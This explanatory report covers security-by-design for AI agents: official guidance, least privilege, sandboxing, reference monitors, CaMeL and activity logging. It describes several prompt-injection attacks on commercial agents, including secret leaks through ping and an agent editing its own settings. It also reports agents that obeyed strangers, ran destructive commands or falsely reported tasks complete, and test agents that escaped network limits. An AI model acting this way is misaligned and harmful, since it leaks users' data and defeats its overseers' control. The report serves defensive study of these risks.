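# Security-by-design for AI agents: making autonomous behaviour visible and evaluating it after release

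## What security-by-design means for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, without a person approving every step. Security-by-design means that the maker is responsible for a system's security and builds it in from the first design decision, instead of adding it after release. The idea comes from ordinary software, where its purpose was to keep attackers out. The purpose is wider for agents, because an agent can delete the wrong files or send a confidential document to a stranger even when nobody has attacked it. Security-by-design for agents therefore covers limits on what the agent can access, records of what it does, tests, and a way to stop it, all in place before it starts work.

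Most of the responsibility falls on the developer and the deployer, which are sometimes the same company. The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs an agent based on that model for its own staff or for customers.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to next week and to tell everyone on the invitation.

The model at the centre is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that a developer has trained on a large amount of text to respond to text with text. It cannot open a calendar on its own. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this by running the model's tool calls. It also passes inputs to the model and enforces limits. The harness first assembles a single long text containing the deployer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool (here,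 one for calendars and one for email).

The model first writes that it needs the list of invitees and their free hours. This is its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Then it writes a tool call, a structured request for Thursday's calendar entry. The harness checks that the agent is allowed to make this call and attaches a credential, a secret key or token that shows the calendar service that the request comes from an authorised account. The service returns the invitees, the harness adds them to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The harness may also add something from memory, the store of notes an agent keeps between tasks, such as a note that the finance director never takes meetings on Mondays. After a few more passes, the meeting is set for ten on Wednesday and the emails have been sent. The model then writes a closing message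 instead of another tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one task. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write it as $\tau = (o_{0:T}, a_{0:T-1}, r_{0:T-1})$, where $o$ is the observations the agent received, $a$ the actions it took, and $r$ the rewards or preference signals that followed. Their formula leaves out the reasoning text, which an investigator will usually want because an agent can send the same email for a good reason or a bad one. They stress that a small early error can cascade. For example, a model that misreads a date at the start may schedule a meeting in the wrong week even if it makes no further mistakes.

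Even on this errand, an agent that finds no common slot could do harm by deleting a colleague's medical appointment to create one. That would be an out-of-scope action, meaning any action outside the task and permissions the operator set, whatever its cause. The usual protection is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. Under that rule, the agent's credential would let it see when the invitees are free and change the one meeting, but not change or delete the appointment.

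### From ordinary software to AI

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies set out the modern doctrine in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2023). They complained that manufacturers shipped software, waited for customers to run into flaws, and left them to install the patches at their own expense. The agencies wanted products "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" and secure by default, with protective settings switched on from the start at no extra charge, much as seatbelts come with every new car. They also wanted manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be open about flaws, and make security the business of senior executives.

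One of their recommended tactics, using parameterised queries, shows how a manufacturer can remove a whole class of flaw. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. A manufacturer that repairs one form at a time can miss the next. Parameterised queries send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs that text as a command.

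Did any of this apply to AI? Two CISA staff members, Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argued that it did, on the plain ground that AI is software. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input, but can also just break into the machine that runs the model. They concluded that problems peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, and they accepted that such problems would remain. ASD's ACSC's *Overview*, the Australian copy of the doctrine's second edition of October 2023, extends the principles to AI makers while allowing that some practices may need modification. (ASD's ACSC is the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre.)

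A month later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and 21 other agencies. Claire W (2023), in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, linked them to the AI Safety Summit the UK had hosted at the start of that November. CISA (2023) emphasised that they apply to every kind of AI system, not only the most advanced models. They cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Agents were not the main concern in 2023, but several items apply closely to them. Under the guidelines, providers should restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as amending files. They should also apply least privilege, monitor the running system's inputs and behaviour, and treat a major update like a new version, because a change of model, data or prompt can change what the system does.

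The American programme behind the doctrine has since lost momentum. Companies that signed CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* made a voluntary, not legally binding promise of good-faith effort over one year. About 300 had signed by April 2025, when the two senior advisers who helped lead the work announced they were leaving, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). CISA's acting director told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that the approach would "evolve" and that the agency remained committed to the principles.

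Security-by-design sets fairly clear duties for the providers and customers of ordinary products. NCSC and its partners put responsibility on the provider because users typically lack the visibility and expertise to judge the risks. The provider should make the safest settings the default and tell users about any risk it could not remove. ASD's ACSC and its partners ask customers to be "secure by demand", which means questioning vendors before buying and pressing them to publish what they have done.

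This argument applies only partly to agents. A developer knows its model far better than any customer does, but may not know which mailboxes and payment systems a deployer has connected to it. The deployer therefore has some of the relevant knowledge and controls most of the permissions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia, where 30 experts found responsibility spread even more widely, across the makers of models, connecting software, third-party tools and downstream services. The paper argues for designing accountability into the agent's operation instead of assigning blame after a failure.

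### What changes with agents

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote, while an agent is given an outcome and works out the steps itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and five other government agencies, gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The example involves neither an attacker nor a conventional programming error.

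Agents also mix instructions with data. An LLM has no built-in counterpart to the parameterised query, so the deployer's rules, the employee's request and the body of every email the agent opens all reach the model as text. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. An invitee to the budget meeting could reply that Wednesday is fine and add a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages in the mailbox to an outside address. Qi and colleagues cite a real flaw of this type, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. A specially written email could lead it to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw was later patched. For prompt injection in general, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend filters and input checks but say only that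 these "partially mitigate" many common risks.

An agent can also respond to the same prompt with different actions on different occasions, through chance in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text, or changes in the environment. Jenkins and colleagues add that agents behave differently in a chain with other agents than in isolation. This variation weakens what a passed test can prove. If an agent fails in one run out of a thousand, and runs are independent, a tester who runs it a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$), while a deployer who gives it ten thousand tasks a day should expect about ten failures daily. A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result, so good test results may reveal little about how the agent behaves in use.

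The original definition doesn't fit all of this well, because it mentions only malicious actors. In a footnote to the first edition, CISA and its partners limited the word "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. The 2026 guidance covers threats to agents and also covers risks from the agents' own behaviour.

Protecting an agent from attackers requires authentication, patching, vetted tools and filtered inputs. These measures would not have stopped the agent that deleted the medical appointment, because its credential was genuine, its software was up to date, and nobody had tampered with the request. Protecting other people from the agent requires measures that still work when the agent runs as designed, such as narrow permissions, human approval before an irreversible step, and a way to halt the task. Some measures serve both purposes. Narrow permissions limit what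 an agent can do whether it has been hijacked or is mistaken, which is a large part of the case for least privilege.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six agencies issued *Careful adoption*: ASD's ACSC, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The agencies treat agent security as part of ordinary cyber security and sort the risks into five groups.

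Privilege risks come from too much access. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent. In the agencies' scenario, a customer-support agent checks permissions once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the agent still relies on the old approval to reach sensitive account functions.

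Behaviour risks concern what the agent itself does. For example, an insider without IT privileges asks an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. For example, several agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and some accept others' invented outputs as true. Accountability risks arise after something has gone wrong. If a chain of agents wrongly approves a payment, scattered logs and opaque reasoning may prevent anyone from establishing which component or design choice was at fault.

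These scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often such things happen. The groups also overlap, since excessive access drives the privilege, design and behaviour scenarios. The document sets out to cover harm from agents themselves, but its scenarios rely heavily on attackers. Even the behaviour scenario depends on a malicious insider writing the prompt. The uptime example, which the agencies give only a few lines, better illustrates the newer problem of agents causing harm without an attacker.

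Their overall position is cautious. In the introduction they write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but in the conclusion they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". The introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, while the conclusion treats those tasks as a starting point. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a July edition with changes made in September, retains the word "only".

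If the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is read as an upper limit, it fits poorly with the agencies' own account of how agents are used. They open the guidance by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. There is plainly a gap between advice and practice, but the agencies give no figures, so its size is hard to judge. They also recommend safeguards for high-stakes actions, including human approval on top of agreement among several agents. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for these safeguards.

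There is nonetheless a good argument for the ceiling. An organisation that starts small and expands needs some way to tell when expansion is safe. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation for that purpose, but in the same document they concede that gaps in present evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If the tests are that weak, keeping the stakes low is one of the few protections that does not depend on them. However, the risk of a task depends on the access that comes with it. Scheduling meetings is low-risk work unless the agent can read every meeting in the company. The advice therefore works better as a limit on what an agent can reach and damage than as a list of permitted tasks, and a deployer already past that limit has reason to withdraw access before adding any.

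The agencies' closing instruction applies under either reading. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the meeting assistant, this could mean keeping deleted calendar entries for a month, capping the number of emails per task, and requiring the employee's confirmation before anything leaves the company.

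Securing an agent starts with limiting the data, tools and credentials it can reach, and continues throughout the agent's life. The system next has to record the agent's trajectories so that people can review them. Before general release, the developer can give outside evaluators early access to test the model, then release it in stages, with few users or few permissions at first. Continuous evaluation, the repeated and planned testing of a system after release, is necessary because the model, the tools and the uses all change. The system also needs monitoring, the observation of real use to detect failures, attacks or out-of-scope actions. Monitoring becomes harder when an agent's work crosses several organisations and none of them sees all of it. If monitoring reveals a problem, someone must be able to stop the agent, find out what happened and report it. Someone other than the developer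 and the deployer also has to check that they did what they claim.

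## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

*Careful adoption*, the May 2026 joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, describes an invented scenario in which an organisation saves staff time by letting a purchasing agent approve orders and write to suppliers by itself. The organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, while the audit log shows a trusted agent doing its job. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, because someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

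The organisation made its mistakes before the agent ran, when it decided what the agent could reach.

### The design decisions, in order

The deployer first decides how much autonomy the task needs. The UK's NCSC put this step first in interim advice of 20 August 2026, which followed several incidents of AI models doing things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace the advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A purchasing agent, for example, can compare quotes and draft orders unsupervised, but may never need the power to pay. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest asking even earlier whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all or could itself be dropped. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions require a person's approval.

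Each agent then gets its own identity and cryptographic keys, instead of borrowing an employee's account or sharing a key with other agents. The organisation keeps a register of its agents and refuses requests from any agent or key that is not on it. It can then cut off one agent without locking out an employee or other agents. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for third parties to see where an agent's activity comes from.

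Credentials should be short-lived, since a stolen permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, with extra rights issued just before a high-impact action and revoked straight afterwards. If the purchasing agent's payment token lasts ten minutes, a thief who finds it the next morning cannot use it.

Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who is already steering the agent, so a central policy service should also check at every call whether the agent may take this action now, on behalf of this person. Checking the person's rights as well as the agent's is the classic remedy for a confused deputy. For example, a junior employee who can't approve payments shouldn't be able to do it by asking the agent. The system in the agencies' customer-support scenario was flawed because it checked authorisation only at start-up.

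The NCSC advises always running agents in a "robust sandbox" that controls what they can communicate with, both on the local machine and over the network. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can access only the files, programs and connections it has permission to use. The agent's settings, permissions and logs should be stored where the agent can't change them.

The sandbox usually limits network access with an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the agent may contact. The purchasing agent might need the finance system, the mail server and a dozen supplier websites. Whoever writes the list needs to consider what each service lets the agent do. If the list includes a file-sharing site that accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can still send contracts to a stranger.

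The next control is human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would cause serious harm. The agencies' examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For the purchasing agent, the obvious candidates are new suppliers, changed bank details and large payments.

The last decision is how to undo what the agent has done. The agencies recommend versioning and rollback, so that staff can restore an earlier version of a document the agent has altered, such as a contract. Bank transfers are harder to reverse, so the deployer may have to delay them to allow time for cancellation, for example by having the payment service hold each one for four hours. The NCSC adds that the organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately.

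### Payment limits for the purchasing agent

The agencies attach no sums to their scenario, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the payment service refuses any payment above $5,000 and allows at most 20 payments a day. An attacker who controls the agent can still take $20 \times 5{,}000 = 100{,}000$ dollars in a day. If a person must also approve any payment that would take the day's unapproved total above $2,000, the attacker can take at most $2,000 a day without approval. If nobody notices for five working days, the unapproved loss is at most $10,000 instead of $500,000.

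The rule also delays legitimate payments. If an organisation pays 15 invoices a day at $400 each, five will go straight through and ten will wait for a person to approve them. The organisation could exempt established suppliers whose bank details have not changed. An attacker would then try to change those details, so that change needs approval as well. Payment limits also do not protect the contracts, which the attacker in the scenario altered too.

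The payment service itself has to track total spending across agents. Otherwise, if the purchasing agent can start ten helper agents with a $2,000 allowance each, the real limit is $20,000. Instructions telling the agent to stay below $2,000 don't enforce the limit, because the model may follow an attacker's text instead.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. The paper draws on the history of image recognition, where researchers tried for years to make models resist deceptive inputs and attackers repeatedly got round the defences. It argues that language models show the same pattern.

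They draw a comparison with an operating system, which runs untrusted programs. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether it is allowed to, and the check is the same whether the program is working properly, faulty or malicious. In an agent, a component called a reference monitor would do this job by intercepting every action the model requests and permitting or refusing it according to a written policy. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. The monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system make up the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The model is outside it. They do not count it as a security violation if a hijacked model tries to email the customer list to a stranger and the monitor blocks the attempt.

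The paper describes a second language model as an unsatisfactory monitor, because an attacker can craft text to fool that model too, and nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. With explicit rules, a deployer can tighten security by shrinking the set of permitted actions from $A$ to $A' \subset A$, and know that everything the old policy excluded stays excluded, provided enforcement still works. Retraining a model to resist one attack gives no such assurance about other attacks.

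Government agencies take a similar position on prompt injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. It argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact with a language model, so a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) puts the point more bluntly and calls for controls in the harness.

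In an update on harnesses for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) reports that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to an agent's capability as the model does, and that a good one can bring mid-tier models close to the results of the best. Separate guidance, announced in ASD's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, covers the harness's influence on security, governance and operational risk. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise treats the harness as a layer for governance as well as engineering. The harness gives an agent its reach and is also where a deployer can restrict that reach, so a deployer who improves the harness may need to review the limits even if the model hasn't changed.

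### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position by examining which established security principles were violated in eleven published attacks on commercial agents and related tools. It uses least privilege and four other principles. Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter the trusted parts. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request and can't be bypassed. Secure information flow means that private data can't reach places that aren't authorised to receive it, even through a series of permitted steps. The last principle, the human weak link, requires a design to allow for people who misread a prompt or misconfigure a policy.

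They found a failure of information flow in all eleven attacks. The table lists the other principles they name in their summary or case descriptions.

| Target | What the attack led to | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory feature | The app sent all later conversations to an attacker, hidden in the address of an invisible image | Least privilege, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | The agent read secret keys and leaked them through the network look-up that the `ping` command makes | Least privilege |
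| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The assistant hid private data in a link, which the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent put its entire file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent sent secrets to an outside server using its own shell or browser | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A malicious ticket in a task tracker led the agent to leak credentials | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
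| Amp | The agent edited its own settings so that the attacker's code could run | Tamper resistance |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| DeepSeek | A script ran in the user's browser and stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | The model's output contained control codes, which the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
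| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | The agent pasted a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The Claude Code attack shows that one exempted command can be enough to leak data. The tool required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its makers had exempted `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. To find that computer, `ping` first looks up its name. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to put a secret key in the name, so the look-up sent the key to the attacker's server.

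A simple fix proposed for Amp is to prevent the agent from changing its settings file. The remedies proposed for other agents admittedly fall short. For example, Copilot's defenders could filter suspicious links, but nobody can list every safe web address.

The analysis makes a good case that familiar principles apply to agents, but it is weaker evidence that they would have stopped the attacks, because the authors reasoned backwards from published accounts rather than rebuilding the systems and repeating the attacks. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the write-ups of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog, Embrace the Red, is listed among the authors' affiliations. Every case involves an outside attacker, so none tests the claim that the same principles would contain an agent that goes wrong by itself.

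### Agents with few limits

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe what can happen when most of these limits are missing. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with access to email and Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies of failure, including agents obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information, running destructive commands and using resources unchecked. In some cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not.

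The set-up explains much of this. The agents had unrestricted access to the shell, through which a user can run any command on a machine, and some had administrator rights. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools and let them edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Least privilege would have blocked most of the destructive commands. Read-only instructions would have made a corrupted agent easier to restore. A caller's displayed name did not prove who was asking, so checking identity at each request is directly relevant to the cases of impersonation and obedience to strangers. Rate limits, which the joint guidance recommends, would have interrupted runaway loops.

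The agents were sandboxed in virtual machines, which kept them away from the researchers' own computers. But much of the harm concerned the mailboxes, files and conversations that the agents were supposed to use, and a sandbox can't protect what the deployer has put inside it. In one case, an agent facing a dispute about confidentiality disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting a message, and nobody had properly verified that the sensitive information was gone. Giving the agent a tool that could only delete individual messages would have been safer in that case.

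The study has no comparison group with tighter limits, so the link between each missing limit and each failure is an inference. Its results also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since the participants were looking for failures and needed only one example of each. Shapira and colleagues claim only to have shown that such vulnerabilities exist in realistic settings. They also report five cases in which attempts did not succeed, including one where an agent refused to help with email spoofing. That refusal came from the model rather than from any limit on its permissions.

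### The case for more robust models

The alternative is to train the model to ignore planted instructions and to use other models to screen its inputs and outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that these defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that external controls take engineering time and reduce the agent's speed and usefulness.

A stronger argument for robust models is that many harmful actions fall within an agent's permissions. A purchasing agent that is allowed to pay a $400 invoice can also pay a fake one for $400. No spending limit would block the fake invoice without also blocking the real one, so spotting the fake takes something that can read the invoice and notice that the company never ordered the goods. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" raise the same difficulty, because formal policy languages can't express what counts as sensitive,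 which depends on the context.

Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any confinement. In internal test runs with some model safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents used a shared software package service to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that the containment was incomplete because the package service could make outside requests for the agents and nothing checked those requests. That diagnosis is fair, but it would fit almost any escape in hindsight, and it doesn't tell a deployer how to find the next gap in enforcement before an agent exploits it.

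The authors argue against relying on the model alone because its behaviour varies between runs and attackers adapt. Adding a guard model gives limited extra protection, because attackers can prepare inputs that defeat both models. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports a more moderate conclusion from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that developers can make attacks harder and more expensive by hardening AI systems, but have to keep testing and updating the defences.

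For a deployer, robust training reduces how often an agent goes wrong, and external limits cap the damage each failure can do. If a model resists 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can try a thousand times should expect about ten successes. The $2,000 daily limit holds however many attempts succeed, but within that limit only good judgement, from the model or a person, will stop a fake invoice. The position paper recommends both approaches and objects only to making the model the sole safeguard.

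### CaMeL: keeping untrusted data out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses models to plan and read while ordinary software controls what the agent does. For example, an employee might ask the purchasing agent to find today's invoice from the paper supplier and pay it.

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never sees the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
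2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the extraction step, it hands the email to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return the requested values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might say that the agent may pay only an account number that comes from the company's supplier register. Here the number came from an email, so the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

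Suppose the invoice contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outsider. The quarantined model may well follow this instruction, but it cannot send anything. The privileged model never reads the line, so the line cannot add a step to the program. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false account number, so the system needs the labels and the policy as well as separating the two models.

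Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what they call provable security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent an undefended agent completed. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, provided the policy and the interpreter are correct. It does not cover cases where a planted text merely causes a false summary, which the employee then reads and believes.

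Later work has focused on CaMeL's assumptions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, recent systems enforce formal policies strongly, but methods for turning ordinary language into such policies typically rely on a model's unvalidated translation. Labels also cause problems, because when a model combines several sources, the system can only assume that the output carries all of their labels. After a few steps nearly everything carries every label, and the policy must either block most actions or make exceptions. The paper mentions one recent method that plans around these labels and lets people endorse selected data as trusted, which reduced approval requests without making the agent less useful.

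### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

When no rule covers an agent's action, the usual answer is to ask a person, and official advice relies heavily on this. In guidance published in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends having a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other users. But after forty routine requests in a day, an employee may click "approve" without reading, which security engineers call approval fatigue.

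In the purchasing example, if an attacker requests the full $100,000 in a day, $2,000 goes through unapproved and $98,000 waits for a person to review. The loss is $2,000 if the approver catches every bad request, but $2{,}000 + 0.1 \times 98{,}000 = 11{,}800$ dollars if the approver passes a tenth of them by value. That is still far below $100,000, but most of it comes from requests the approver passed.

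People also switch approvals off. The attack on Cursor worked only where a developer had disabled confirmation for the task tracker or turned on a mode that runs most actions automatically. In the Operator case, the position paper rejects asking users to confirm every page the agent visits, since they may lack the expertise or patience to judge. The paper doesn't measure how fast attention declines, but these cases favour asking rarely and about something a person can judge. For example, "Pay $1,900 to a supplier added this morning?" is a better request than a prompt for each of the 30 clicks that led to it.

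Tight limits also make agents less useful, sometimes for the work they were meant to do. An agent often has to learn from what it reads, such as the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface, and a strict rule against following instructions found in data would forbid that. The permissions an agent needs also change with the task. It may need one folder in the morning and another in the afternoon, and nobody yet has a reliable way to derive the right permissions from a request in plain English.

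A purchasing agent is easier to restrict than a general assistant because its work is repetitive and it takes few important actions. Its deployer can list which suppliers it may pay, from which account and up to what amount, and enforcing these limits does little to reduce its usefulness. The deployer of a general assistant with a browser and a shell cannot write such a list, and has to give it broad permissions, interrupt it often for approval, or narrow its job. Only narrowing the job reduces the possible damage without relying on someone's attention.

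## Recording what an agent does

A purchasing agent that stays within every limit can still pay a false invoice, and without a record of what led to the payment, its deployer will struggle to explain it. Running the agent again may not reproduce what happened, a problem that a NIST workshop on AI incidents also identified, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. In principle, agents should be easier to follow than employees. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build them to record their own activity automatically, but concludes that visibility remains limited.

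The idea of visibility comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why. The paper concentrates on agents already in use, because a test before release can't account for tools that a deployer connects afterwards. It assesses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

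### The three measures since 2024

An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. For example, it could be included in the header of a request to a bank. Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an agent card, which might list the agent's permissions, test results and any earlier incidents. The bank could then refuse agents that fall short of its security standards.

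Standards bodies have since worked mainly on the identifier itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), proposes a more concrete scheme that reuses existing internet standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://example-firm.com/purchasing-agent`, and a short-lived credential that ties a cryptographic key to that identifier. The model must never have access to the credential, so planted text can't trick the model into revealing it. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards,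 had adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still a work in progress.

Practice is well behind. API Evangelist, a commentator who scores companies' programming interfaces, finds that almost every provider he scores still authenticates agents with a long-lived key in a request header. Such a key proves only that the sender has it, and an employee, several agents and a thief might all be using the same one. Even the IETF scheme doesn't require the test results and incident history that Chan and colleagues wanted on the card.

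In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can interrupt it. This doesn't require a stored log, just as a chat filter can delete a message without keeping a copy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring with alerts and a means of halting the agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all tool-using work in the external deployment of its model GPT-6 Astra, which takes significant computing power. But real-time monitoring can catch only problems that are immediately recognisable. A hiring agent's bias, for example, may show up only after hundreds of decisions.

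Activity logs keep an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Agent frameworks already kept some logs in 2024, each in its own format. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has the closest thing to a common format. It describes a task as a trace made up of spans, each covering one timed operation such as a model call or a tool call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines shared names for the details of these operations. The database company Greptime (2026) lists recent additions, including a span for a whole workflow. The conventions are unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

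Legal requirements for logging are also slow to take effect. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the start dates as December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An ordinary purchasing agent may not count as high-risk.

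### Six layers of records

An agent's work leaves records in several places, and different people hold these records. The table shows a typical arrangement for an agent that a company runs on a developer's model.

| Layer | What its records show | What they miss | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text the model received, its reasoning and its output | Whether a requested action took place | Developer or model host, with a partial copy at the deployer |
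| Harness | Tool calls, permission checks, changes to memory | Actions that bypass the harness, and anything it fails to write | Deployer |
| Host | Commands, files and programs on the agent's machine | The purpose of a command, and effects on other machines | Deployer or cloud provider |
| Network | Addresses contacted, times, amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic | Deployer or cloud provider |
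| Identity | Credentials issued, for which agent and user, with what approval | What the agent did with a credential | Whoever runs the authorisation server |
| Receiving system | The effect, such as a payment or a delivered email | The instructions and reasoning behind it | Bank, mail provider or other service |

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a false invoice because of a sentence planted in an email. On the network, the payment looks like any other connection to the bank. The host runs no unusual program, and the authorisation server has issued a valid credential. Only the model and harness records contain the planted sentence, and only the bank can confirm that the money left. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop said conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. They recommended "reasoning-layer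 telemetry", meaning records from inside the agent's decision process.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what an agent should log, including incoming messages, prompt construction, permission checks, credential access, memory updates and network requests. The list includes both accepted and rejected requests. Rejected requests are easy to leave out because no action follows them, but several refused payments in a row may be the first sign that someone is steering the agent.

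*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, deployers for protecting the logs and setting alerts on them, and whoever coordinates several agents for keeping their records consistent. To link these records, each request needs a correlation identifier, a reference number that every system copies into its own record. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which is difficult when an agent makes several similar payments in the same minute. The investigator also needs permission to see records that other organisations hold.

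### One payment, field by field

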